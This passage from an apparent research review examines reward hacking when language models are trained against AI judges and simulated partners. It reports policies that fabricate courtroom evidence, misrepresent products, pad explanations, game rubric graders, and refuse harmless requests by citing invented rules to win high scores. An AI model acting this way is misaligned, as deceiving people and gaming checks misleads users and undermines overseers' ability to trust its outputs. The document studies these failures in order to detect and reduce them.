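| Elections: win rate | 50 | 52.41 | 53.04 | 50 | 54.16 | 54.87 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
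| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: win rate | 50 | 55.44 | 57.51 | 50 | 52.82 | 52.43 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons with an untrained model. Both exceptions were for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.78% to 6.64% in one and 5.53% in the other, even though the trained model won more often.

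Most of the starting rates are low, so even small absolute increases look large in relative terms. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, from 0.91% to 1.43% of pitches, or about five more pitches in 1,024. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled with text feedback, a larger absolute increase of about three posts in every hundred.

The paper's summary also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but deceptive marketing rose 5.7% in the Llama run that produced that gain. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Only the social media figures come from a single run.

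### How strong is the evidence of harm?

El and Zou argue that competition for approval pushes models toward deception. Their sales results for Qwen fit this poorly, because rejection fine-tuning raised misrepresentation by more than half while the win rate barely changed. If the false claims had persuaded the audience, Qwen should have won more often. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might make it less accurate regardless of which messages are selected. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages would have helped test this.

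The definitions of harm are rough as well. The check for disinformation flags numbers in a message that aren't in the source. It catches a post that reports 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78, but misses a false claim with no number. The check for populism flags charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate might use sincerely.

People agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 sample messages for each harm except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. Half of the messages in each sample were positive cases, so the samples provide little evidence of how often GPT-4o raises false alarms when only one message in a hundred is harmful. El and Zou ran each check three times, which measures how consistent GPT-4o is but not how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

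They also repeated the experiment with listeners described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales rose by an average of 18.0% and populist language by 19.3%. Election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%, so the evidence is stronger for the first two harms.

In the most useful check, El and Zou showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 people and asked which description in each pair would make them more likely to buy. One came from the untrained Llama and the other from the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as its 55.9% with the simulated audience. The published p-value of 0.00016 was calculated as if the choices were independent, which overstates the certainty because they came from only 38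 people judging 49 pairs.

This suggests that Llama had learned something that appeals to people and not just to GPT-4o-mini. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.60%, only about one of the 49 trained descriptions would have contained a misrepresentation, so the result doesn't show that deception was what appealed to them. El and Zou ran the human test for one model on one task, so the results for elections and social media depend entirely on simulated listeners.

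The prompt always included an instruction to stay truthful, but this didn't prevent the increases. Other sales agents have ignored similar instructions. In *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a test with simulated customers, agents sometimes offered discounts that weren't in their product scripts, despite instructions to keep to the guidelines.

### Fabricated evidence in a courtroom game

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, give much stronger evidence that rewarding persuasion produces deception. They used reinforcement learning over several turns, and a task in which false claims are easier to identify. The policy plays a prosecutor in a historical case from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. It has a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which reports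 its probability of convicting after each turn. The reward is

r = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1f

where μ₀ is the juror's probability at the start, μ₃ is its probability after the third turn, and f is a score for using the correct format. A prosecutor who moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.8 therefore earns 0.7 plus the format bonus, whether the argument is honest or not.

Before training, a policy built on Qwen3-4B moved a stubborn juror (one that started at 0.1) by an average of 0.49. After 100 steps of GRPO, the average was 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The policy also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Fabrication also increased on two tasks absent from training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

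The policy fabricated evidence more often when it trained against a stubborn juror than against a neutral one. By the end of training, it did so in nearly all games with the stubborn juror and in 73% with the neutral one. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B played the juror and also audited the transcripts, so the model that found the fabrications was the same one they had helped to persuade.

Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 games, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and prompt used. The tactics most closely associated with a persuaded juror included misrepresentation, pressure and false information, but also some honest ones, including logical argument. The reward is the same whichever tactic persuades the juror, so the policy can settle on the one that is easiest to find.

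The researchers also asked the policy whether its own fabricated claims were true. As training went on, it became worse at recognising that they were false, which suggests that some were mistakes rather than deliberate lies. Extra training made the policy almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but it still used about as many dishonest and coercive tactics as before.

Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training. The policy sometimes named the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning and then used them in its message anyway.

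Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic worked better, and together with the list it more than halved the number of these tactics per game. But the policy's persuasiveness improved by only 27%, compared with about 75% in the run without penalties or a list. The best compromise came from first fine-tuning the policy on honest arguments written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini.

A penalty of this kind makes the reward depend on a judge again, and therefore on the judge's errors. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both set the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics afterwards, so part of the improvement could come from deceptive wording that this model fails to detect.

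### When practice partners are unlike people

Simulated people are often easier to deal with than real ones. In an example from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), a simulated customer may open with a full name, email address and order number, while a real one just asks for help returning an order. Simulated customers also tolerate an agent's mistakes and seldom get frustrated.

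In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users but 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the users.

A policy can come to depend on such a partner even when the partner's approval isn't the reward. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained customer-service agents whose reward depended on the final state of a database, for example on whether they had changed a booking correctly. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at one of two temperatures, with the higher temperature making its wording more random. The agent trained with the more predictable customer earned higher rewards in training. Its score on retail tasks stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but when GPT-4.1 did, the score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply.

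The team attributes this to phrasings the agent had learned that drew extra hints from DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent trained with the more varied customer kept its score with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other. The weaker agent would have looked like the better one if the team had tested it only with its practice partner.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary chat model told to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people had typed to chatbots. Then 283 participants worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

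The assistant that had practised with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people saw no improvement. The assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one that had practised with the role-playing model.

The judges' scores had suggested a different result. Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when the same role-player was its partner, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 when its partner was the fine-tuned user. Testing an agent with an unfamiliar partner therefore exposed part of the problem, but the 12-point gain still looked like real progress.

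Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-player, and had judges compare the trained and untrained assistants on tasks set by real users. Starting each conversation with a real person's message and adding personalities such as "impatient" raised the trained assistant's win rate from 55.4% to 61.3%. A larger, more capable role-player brought no significant further gain. Training with the fine-tuned user gave a win rate of 68.4%, and a larger version of that user gave 75.0%. A stronger model seems to help only if it has learned from real people's behaviour.

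Phan and colleagues reached a similar result with agents for eight kinds of interactive task. They fine-tuned a small model on human conversations and trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as changing its requirements or refusing to clarify a request. Agents that practised with this model averaged 29.54 across nine unfamiliar simulated users, compared with 26.10 for agents that practised with GPT-5.5. The team didn't test the trained agents with people.

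Neither study counted false claims, so they show that realistic partners produce more useful agents but not that they produce more honest ones.

Evidence from negotiation and persuasion is more limited and comes from tests with model partners. The SOTOPIA-RL agent kept an advantage with five different partners, though the size of that advantage varied widely. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer facing an unfamiliar GPT-5.4 seller earned a reward of 0.408, compared with 0.182 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) rewards each turn by the change in the listener model's belief, measured from the probabilities that model assigns to possible answers. The resulting policy also persuaded listener models that were not used in its training. These agents learned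 more than the quirks of one partner, but they could still be relying on weaknesses that many language models share.

Varying the partners during training is an obvious next step. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* proposes bargaining against several models or earlier versions of the policy, but leaves this to future work. The clearest support comes from *PopGen* (2026), which used a cooperative cooking game without negotiation. Agents that practised with a larger and more varied set of partners did better with the most difficult new partners.

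## How does a trained agent find the flaws in its judge?

A policy finds its judge's flaws by trial and error, without needing to recognize them as flaws. Researchers can now partly predict when this starts to cause harm and which flaw the policy will exploit first. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics, programming and single pieces of writing, so it only partly applies to negotiation.

### The over-optimisation curve

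*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the founding study of how policies exploit a flawed reward model. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This large model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and the team trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then used PPO to train policies to score well with a smaller model, and checked the policies' answers with the large one. As training went on, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score, which counts as the true reward in this setup, rose and then fell.

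The curve depends on how far the policy has moved from its starting version. The KL distance measures how much more probable the trained policy makes its own responses than the starting policy did, averaged on a logarithmic scale. At a KL distance of 7.4, a typical response has become about 1,600 times as likely. If d is the square root of this distance, the gain in true reward is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

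where log is the natural logarithm, α sets how quickly the reward rises, and β sets how strongly further training erodes the gain.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. The true reward is 1 at d = 1 and peaks at 1.36 when d = e, or about 2.7. It returns to zero at d = e², or about 7.4, where the policy is no better than before training, and beyond that the policy is worse. KL distance is d², so the peak is at a KL distance of 7.4 and the return to zero is at 55. The policy achieves almost three-quarters of the maximum gain by a KL distance of 1.

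Random scoring errors alone would not produce this fall. If the errors are independent of true quality and vary as much as it does, true reward still rises by about half a point for each extra point of proxy reward. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the policy's drift toward unfamiliar text, where a reward model may, for example, keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

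The formula was fitted to experiments on single answers and has no theoretical derivation. It fails near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues also warn that it may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate their reward model.

### What later work changed

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

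Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL distance the policy is allowed to move. Once K passes about log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the best gain by only about 41%. The rule closely fitted tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but those tests selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and didn't train a policy.

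According to theory cited in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a limit on KL distance also cannot, by itself, stop the agent from exploiting the judge's flaws when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are enormous.

The reward models in these experiments output a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, instead used language models that name the better of two stories. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor predictor of its value in training. One judge agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of test pairs but trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge, which agreed on 82.3%.

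Larger policies also peaked sooner when the judge wrote out its reasoning, at around step 320 with 4 billion parameters and around step 130 with 8 billion. Gao and colleagues had found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL distance. The newer result is in training steps rather than KL distance, but it is still a reason not to assume that a stopping point found with a small policy is safe for a large one. Raychev and colleagues didn't establish a new KL formula, and their reference judge was itself a language model. A high rating from that judge doesn't rule out formulaic writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its highest rating opened with the same line.

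Over-optimisation also appears in conversation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a counsellor's next reply, using a reward model built from psychologists' preferences. The reward rose throughout 200 training steps, but the score on a separate test of counselling conversations peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Letting the trained model practise over several turns with a simulated user didn't prevent the problem.

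### Predicting the first exploited flaw

The curve predicts that true reward will fall, but not what the policy will be doing when it does. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines that question using judges that accept or reject an answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept text that contains no answer, such as stray symbols or a bare assertion that the solution is right. The paper studies 14 patterns of such text.

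A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of responses in a training step, which was 256. The propensity p is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and f is how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

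In one run, the policy produced one pattern in 2.13% of its responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, so about 3.3 responses with that pattern were rewarded per step. The judge accepted a second pattern 90% of the time, but the policy produced it in only 0.59% of responses, so about 1.4 were rewarded per step. The policy began exploiting the first pattern at step 60 but never learned to exploit the second.

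The policy, a small model named Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely produces these patterns unprompted. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. The researchers planted them by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern filled 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these percentages between runs so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how well it fooled the judge. The 36 main runs used seven judges, and each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO. Three of the runs were controls with nothing planted.

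In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone would have predicted the first pattern correctly in 6 of these runs, and the policy's propensity alone in 2. Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began. Before ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues used exposure to predict which pattern the policy would exploit first, and they were right in nine.

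Accuracy on normal answers was also a misleading guide to how often policies would exploit a judge. One judge graded 97.9% of the policy's normal answers correctly, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. A related judge graded 93.3% correctly, and policies exploited it in one run of three. The more accurate judge happened to accept two of the planted patterns far more often.

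The control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which flaw a policy ends up exploiting when its outputs already trigger several, but weak evidence about how often that happens naturally. The unplanted patterns had exposures below 0.03. The paper's timing formula, extrapolated far beyond its data, predicts that exploiting them would take more than 10,000 steps. The planted examples also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, though exposure was an equally good predictor in six later runs where they made up less than 4%.

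Fixing one flaw tends to lead the agent to another. When a rule rejected the first pattern, a different one replaced it after only 10 or 20 steps. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks in everyday dialogue and added a reward based on length, but the policy learned other tricks.

Exposure also does not help predict the second flaw. In six runs, a second pattern began to spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. Once the first pattern fills most of a GRPO group, the group's average reward is high, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can beat that average.

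Training settings also affect how soon cheating becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on programming tasks and recorded when cheating reached half of all responses. Policies that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Sampling more responses per prompt made it come sooner, as did ordering the tasks from easy to hard. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings fixed, so their timing formula may not hold under others.

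### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Lyu and colleagues also compared 12 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair used the same judge and starting policy, but one used hard problems and the other easy ones. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge only on the hard problems. No pair showed exploitation only on the easy problems. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, which might explain some of the difference.

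GRPO itself provides a likely explanation, because it scores each response relative to its group. If the judge accepts a share q of eight responses, each accepted response gets the advantage

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

An accepted response gets an advantage of about 2.5 when the judge accepts only one of the eight in its group, and 0.54 when it accepts six. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore influences training far more when the honest attempts in its group have failed. In the experiment, this influence was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones, because the vulnerable judges accepted roughly a fifth of responses to hard problems and just under two-thirds of those to easy ones.

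Easy problems also favor honest answers. Training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses, so an exploit that passes half the time becomes less common on problems where honest answers pass more often.

Difficulty also seems to encourage cheating without further training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text-based games, and most of them cheated more as the tasks got harder.

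A negotiation can be hard in the same sense. If the buyer's budget is below the lowest price the seller may accept, every honest reply scores poorly, and one that the judge misreads stands out. With graded scores, even a tiny misreading can be enough. If seven replies get 5.0 and a flattering one gets 5.2, the flattering reply's advantage is again about 2.5, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores.

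### Checkers that err in the policy's favour

An answer key for mathematics covers the final answer but usually not the quality of the explanation. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can score the explanation exactly. The policy's explanation must name the features of a request that caused an access rule to allow or block it. There are ten features and 124,416 possible requests, few enough for the program to check them all. The true score rewards naming the deciding features and falls when the policy names irrelevant ones.

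A 4-billion-parameter model was trained against seven kinds of flawed checker, while the exact program scored every response in the background. One flawed checker tested only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision. An explanation that names three deciding features and five irrelevant ones gets full marks on that test, but about 0.55 from the exact program. The model learned to pad its explanations, and by the end of training the flawed checker gave it 0.940, while its score from the exact program had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact program's score instead raised that score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

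Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this from how often the checker preferred the worse of two explanations and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. Too high a score can reward a bad habit that the policy is able to learn, while too low a score mostly wastes a good example.

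Random errors in the checker did harm too, not just generosity. A checker that randomly misread 15% of the features left the policy with a true score of 0.678, almost as low as the padding did. Checkers that gave wrong scores but kept the ranking nearly right did little harm.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In all ten repeat runs with different software and models, training with the checker that encouraged padding lowered the true reward, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 originally. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. They had also built known flaws into most of the flawed checkers. The one language-model judge they tried, a Claude Haiku model that identified which features an explanation cited, ranked explanations fairly well and was slightly strict. The policy trained with it reached 0.865, about as good as one trained on the true score.

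### Auditing a judge of negotiations

Social judges give graded scores and have no answer key. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested graded scores in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. On instruction-following and health questions, they added a bonus to a rubric judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a blessing. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. Within each task, it exploited a feature sooner if good answers tended to contain that feature early in training. Thanks and compliments often accompany good negotiations, so a policy would probably find a judge's bias toward them early.

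Without an answer key, people have to supply the standard. Auditors could begin by listing suspect habits, such as needless compliments, restating what the partner just said, giving in and calling it a compromise, or making promises that fall due after the episode ends. They would then measure how often the starting policy shows each habit with the partner model and scenarios planned for training, counting the hard scenarios separately.

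They would also measure how much the judge overrates the habit. One way is to edit transcripts into two versions with the same deal, one with the habit and one without, and have the judge and a group of people score both. The overrating is how much more the habit raises the judge's score than people's. Because a compliment or a false claim also changes what the partner says next, some of the conversations should continue from the edited message instead of keeping the old ending.

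Suppose compliments appear in 20% of messages and earn 0.5 undeserved points each, while invented rival buyers appear in 2% and earn 2 points each. Multiplying frequency by points gives 0.10 for compliments and 0.04 for invented buyers, so compliments should spread first. Invented buyers could become more common later because they earn more each time. This graded version of exposure is an extrapolation, since Lyu and colleagues tested only judges that accept or reject. It also covers only the habits that someone thought to list.

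The exact-oracle study suggests a broader check, in which people rank pairs of complete negotiations and researchers count how often the judge reverses the ranking. The pairs should include padded and evasive conversations as well as typical ones, because training is likely to lead a policy to pad and evade.

The results of testing a judge go out of date as the policy changes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check in which a stronger judge from another model family rescores the policy's responses every 20 training steps. The check tracks the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of rubric criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. A steady gap points to a fixed bias, and a widening one suggests reward hacking. However, the gap can also stay steady while the policy exploits a weakness that both judges share, as the five judges that scored the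 SOTOPIA-RL agent may have. People therefore need to score some of the conversations during training too.

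## Do stronger judges and more detailed rubrics stop the gaming?

In experiments, stronger judges and more detailed rubrics reduced the damage from policies exploiting their judge's mistakes, but neither reliably stopped it. A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes, and a more detailed rubric leaves less to the judge's discretion. Most of the experiments used single answers to written requests, school mathematics or medical questions, so any conclusion about negotiation is an inference from other tasks.

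### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of judge as sources of reward. Reasoning judges write out an analysis before they give a score, while non-reasoning judges give the score immediately. The reference judge, OpenAI's large open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned from the scores alone. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion, also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning.

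The team then used these judges to train three policies, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. During training, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got a perfect 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the reference judge fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented it. The policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges looked successful, because their reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

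In the answers themselves, however, the policy refused harmless requests, cited an invented rule against them, and praised its own refusal. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times to target this trick, but the judge still gave high scores.

The trick also worked on a second judge, GPT-4.1. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed a small model above Gemini 2.5. The policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies did less well. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result is weaker evidence about judges from other companies.

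A high score from a stronger judge therefore does not prove that an answer is good. If the team had not read the answers, it could have wrongly reported that reasoning judges solve reward hacking.

Agreement with the reference judge on ordinary answers also gave little warning of gaming. The table reports this agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

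| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies, according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.86 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 40 tokens long | 0.80 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning, about 980 tokens long | 0.89 | Very high scores |
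| 4B, imitated reasoning | 0.86 | Very high scores |

The policies that scored well with the reference judge were trained with judges that had learned to copy its reasoning at length. A copy probably shares the original's weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit the copy can exploit the original too. The other judges made more errors that the reference judge didn't share and could detect. If this explanation is right, imitation only hid the reward hacking from the reference judge.

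Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in creative writing. Reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but judges that only named the better story trained higher-rated policies in seven of eight comparisons. The reasoning judges had learned without imitation, an approach that also failed for Liu and colleagues, and the reference judge was a non-reasoning model.

In both studies, the training judges that did better worked like the reference judge. Raychev and colleagues suspect that this similarity explains part of their result. When they had a different model compare stories from two of the eight settings, it chose the non-reasoning judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Neither study had people rate the trained policies, so it is unclear which kind of judge produces answers that people prefer.

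The evidence for larger judges is more consistent. Raychev and colleagues trained a better 4B policy with a 14B judge than with a 4B judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that larger judges that write out their verdicts rely less on superficial features. But the benefit may level off. In *RANGER* (2026), which trained an agent to retrieve information from a graph, enlarging the judge from 8 to 24 billion parameters improved the agent substantially, while enlarging it further to 128 billion helped only slightly. The smallest judge also gave the most generous scores, and Arunkumar and colleagues found in their experiments that generous errors were the more harmful kind.

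### The judge's ability and its lead over the policy

A judge might resist gaming because it is good at telling right from wrong, or because it is much more capable than the policy. In the second case, the judge has to improve whenever the policy does.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations by combining two small policies with eight judges in 12 pairings. The policies solved school mathematics problems. Like a judge of negotiations, each judge had no answer key when deciding whether a solution was correct.

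The judge came to accept more of the policy's answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded the acceptance rate. But average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any pairing, and it often fell. When the reward came from the correct answers instead, the larger policy gained about five points, so the judge's reward was the problem in its case. The smaller policy made no clear gain even then.

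The answers that fooled the judges were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The strongest judge accepted one that correctly gave the number of pictures three people had drawn as 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

The table shows the seven judges that trained the smaller policy. Initial ability is the chance that the judge, before training, scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one.

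| Judge | Initial ability | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after 100 to 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |

Wang measured how deeply a policy had fooled its judge with

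h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted at the start and F is the share it accepted later. For the 7B Qwen judge, h is (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.37, so training took the judge 37% of the way to accepting everything. Across the 12 pairings, h was lower when the judge's initial ability was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Size alone was a poor guide across families, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended anywhere from 0.37 to 0.85.

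To test how much the judge's lead over the policy matters, Wang compared pairings chosen in advance. The lead is wider for the smaller policy with the 3B Qwen judge than for the larger policy with the 7B Qwen judge. If a wider lead protected the judge, h should have taken at least as long to reach 0.5 in the first pairing as in the second. But it took about 26 steps in the first pairing and 90 in the second. Another comparison gave a result in the same direction.

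This counts against the gap as the main explanation, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two statistically. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about policies that are much stronger than their judges. All the judges also answered with a single word, without reasoning.

For negotiation, the result suggests choosing a judge by how well it separates good conversations from bad ones on the particular task. General capability can be a misleading guide. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 judged reputation well but counted lies poorly. The results of Raychev and colleagues show that even task accuracy is only a rough guide.

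### Two ways a rubric can fail

A rubric replaces one vague question about quality with many narrow ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two remaining problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A better judge can stop answers from getting credit for criteria they don't meet, but it can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, each with its own weighted list of criteria. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, or gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues used as their reference judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models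 rejected.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed at 15% to 21% |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed at 19% to 28% |

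The stronger judge made a large difference. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while the policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge at a similar rate.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer implied but never stated, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. All three mistakes are easy to make with negotiation rubrics. For example, if a criterion is "acknowledges the buyer's worry and resolves it", a policy can get full credit from a careless judge by only acknowledging the worry.

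Running three expensive models throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a check that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when they remove the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising. The check can't reveal anything the rubric omits.

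### Better by the rubric, worse overall

To look for omissions, the researchers compared the untrained model to the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims. In science, overall quality fell less, but the judges without a rubric still preferred the untrained model.

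One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded the absence of something bad, such as an error. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

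One weakness in this evidence is that the judges "without a rubric" were still told to score five qualities, including conciseness, and to pay special attention to false claims. A long answer with some errors was bound to score worse as a result. Medical and science experts had agreed fairly well with the panel on individual criteria, but nobody asked them which of the two models gave better answers overall. The team also didn't retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric, so the imbalance is a plausible but unproven cause.

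### Catching the change in the training logs

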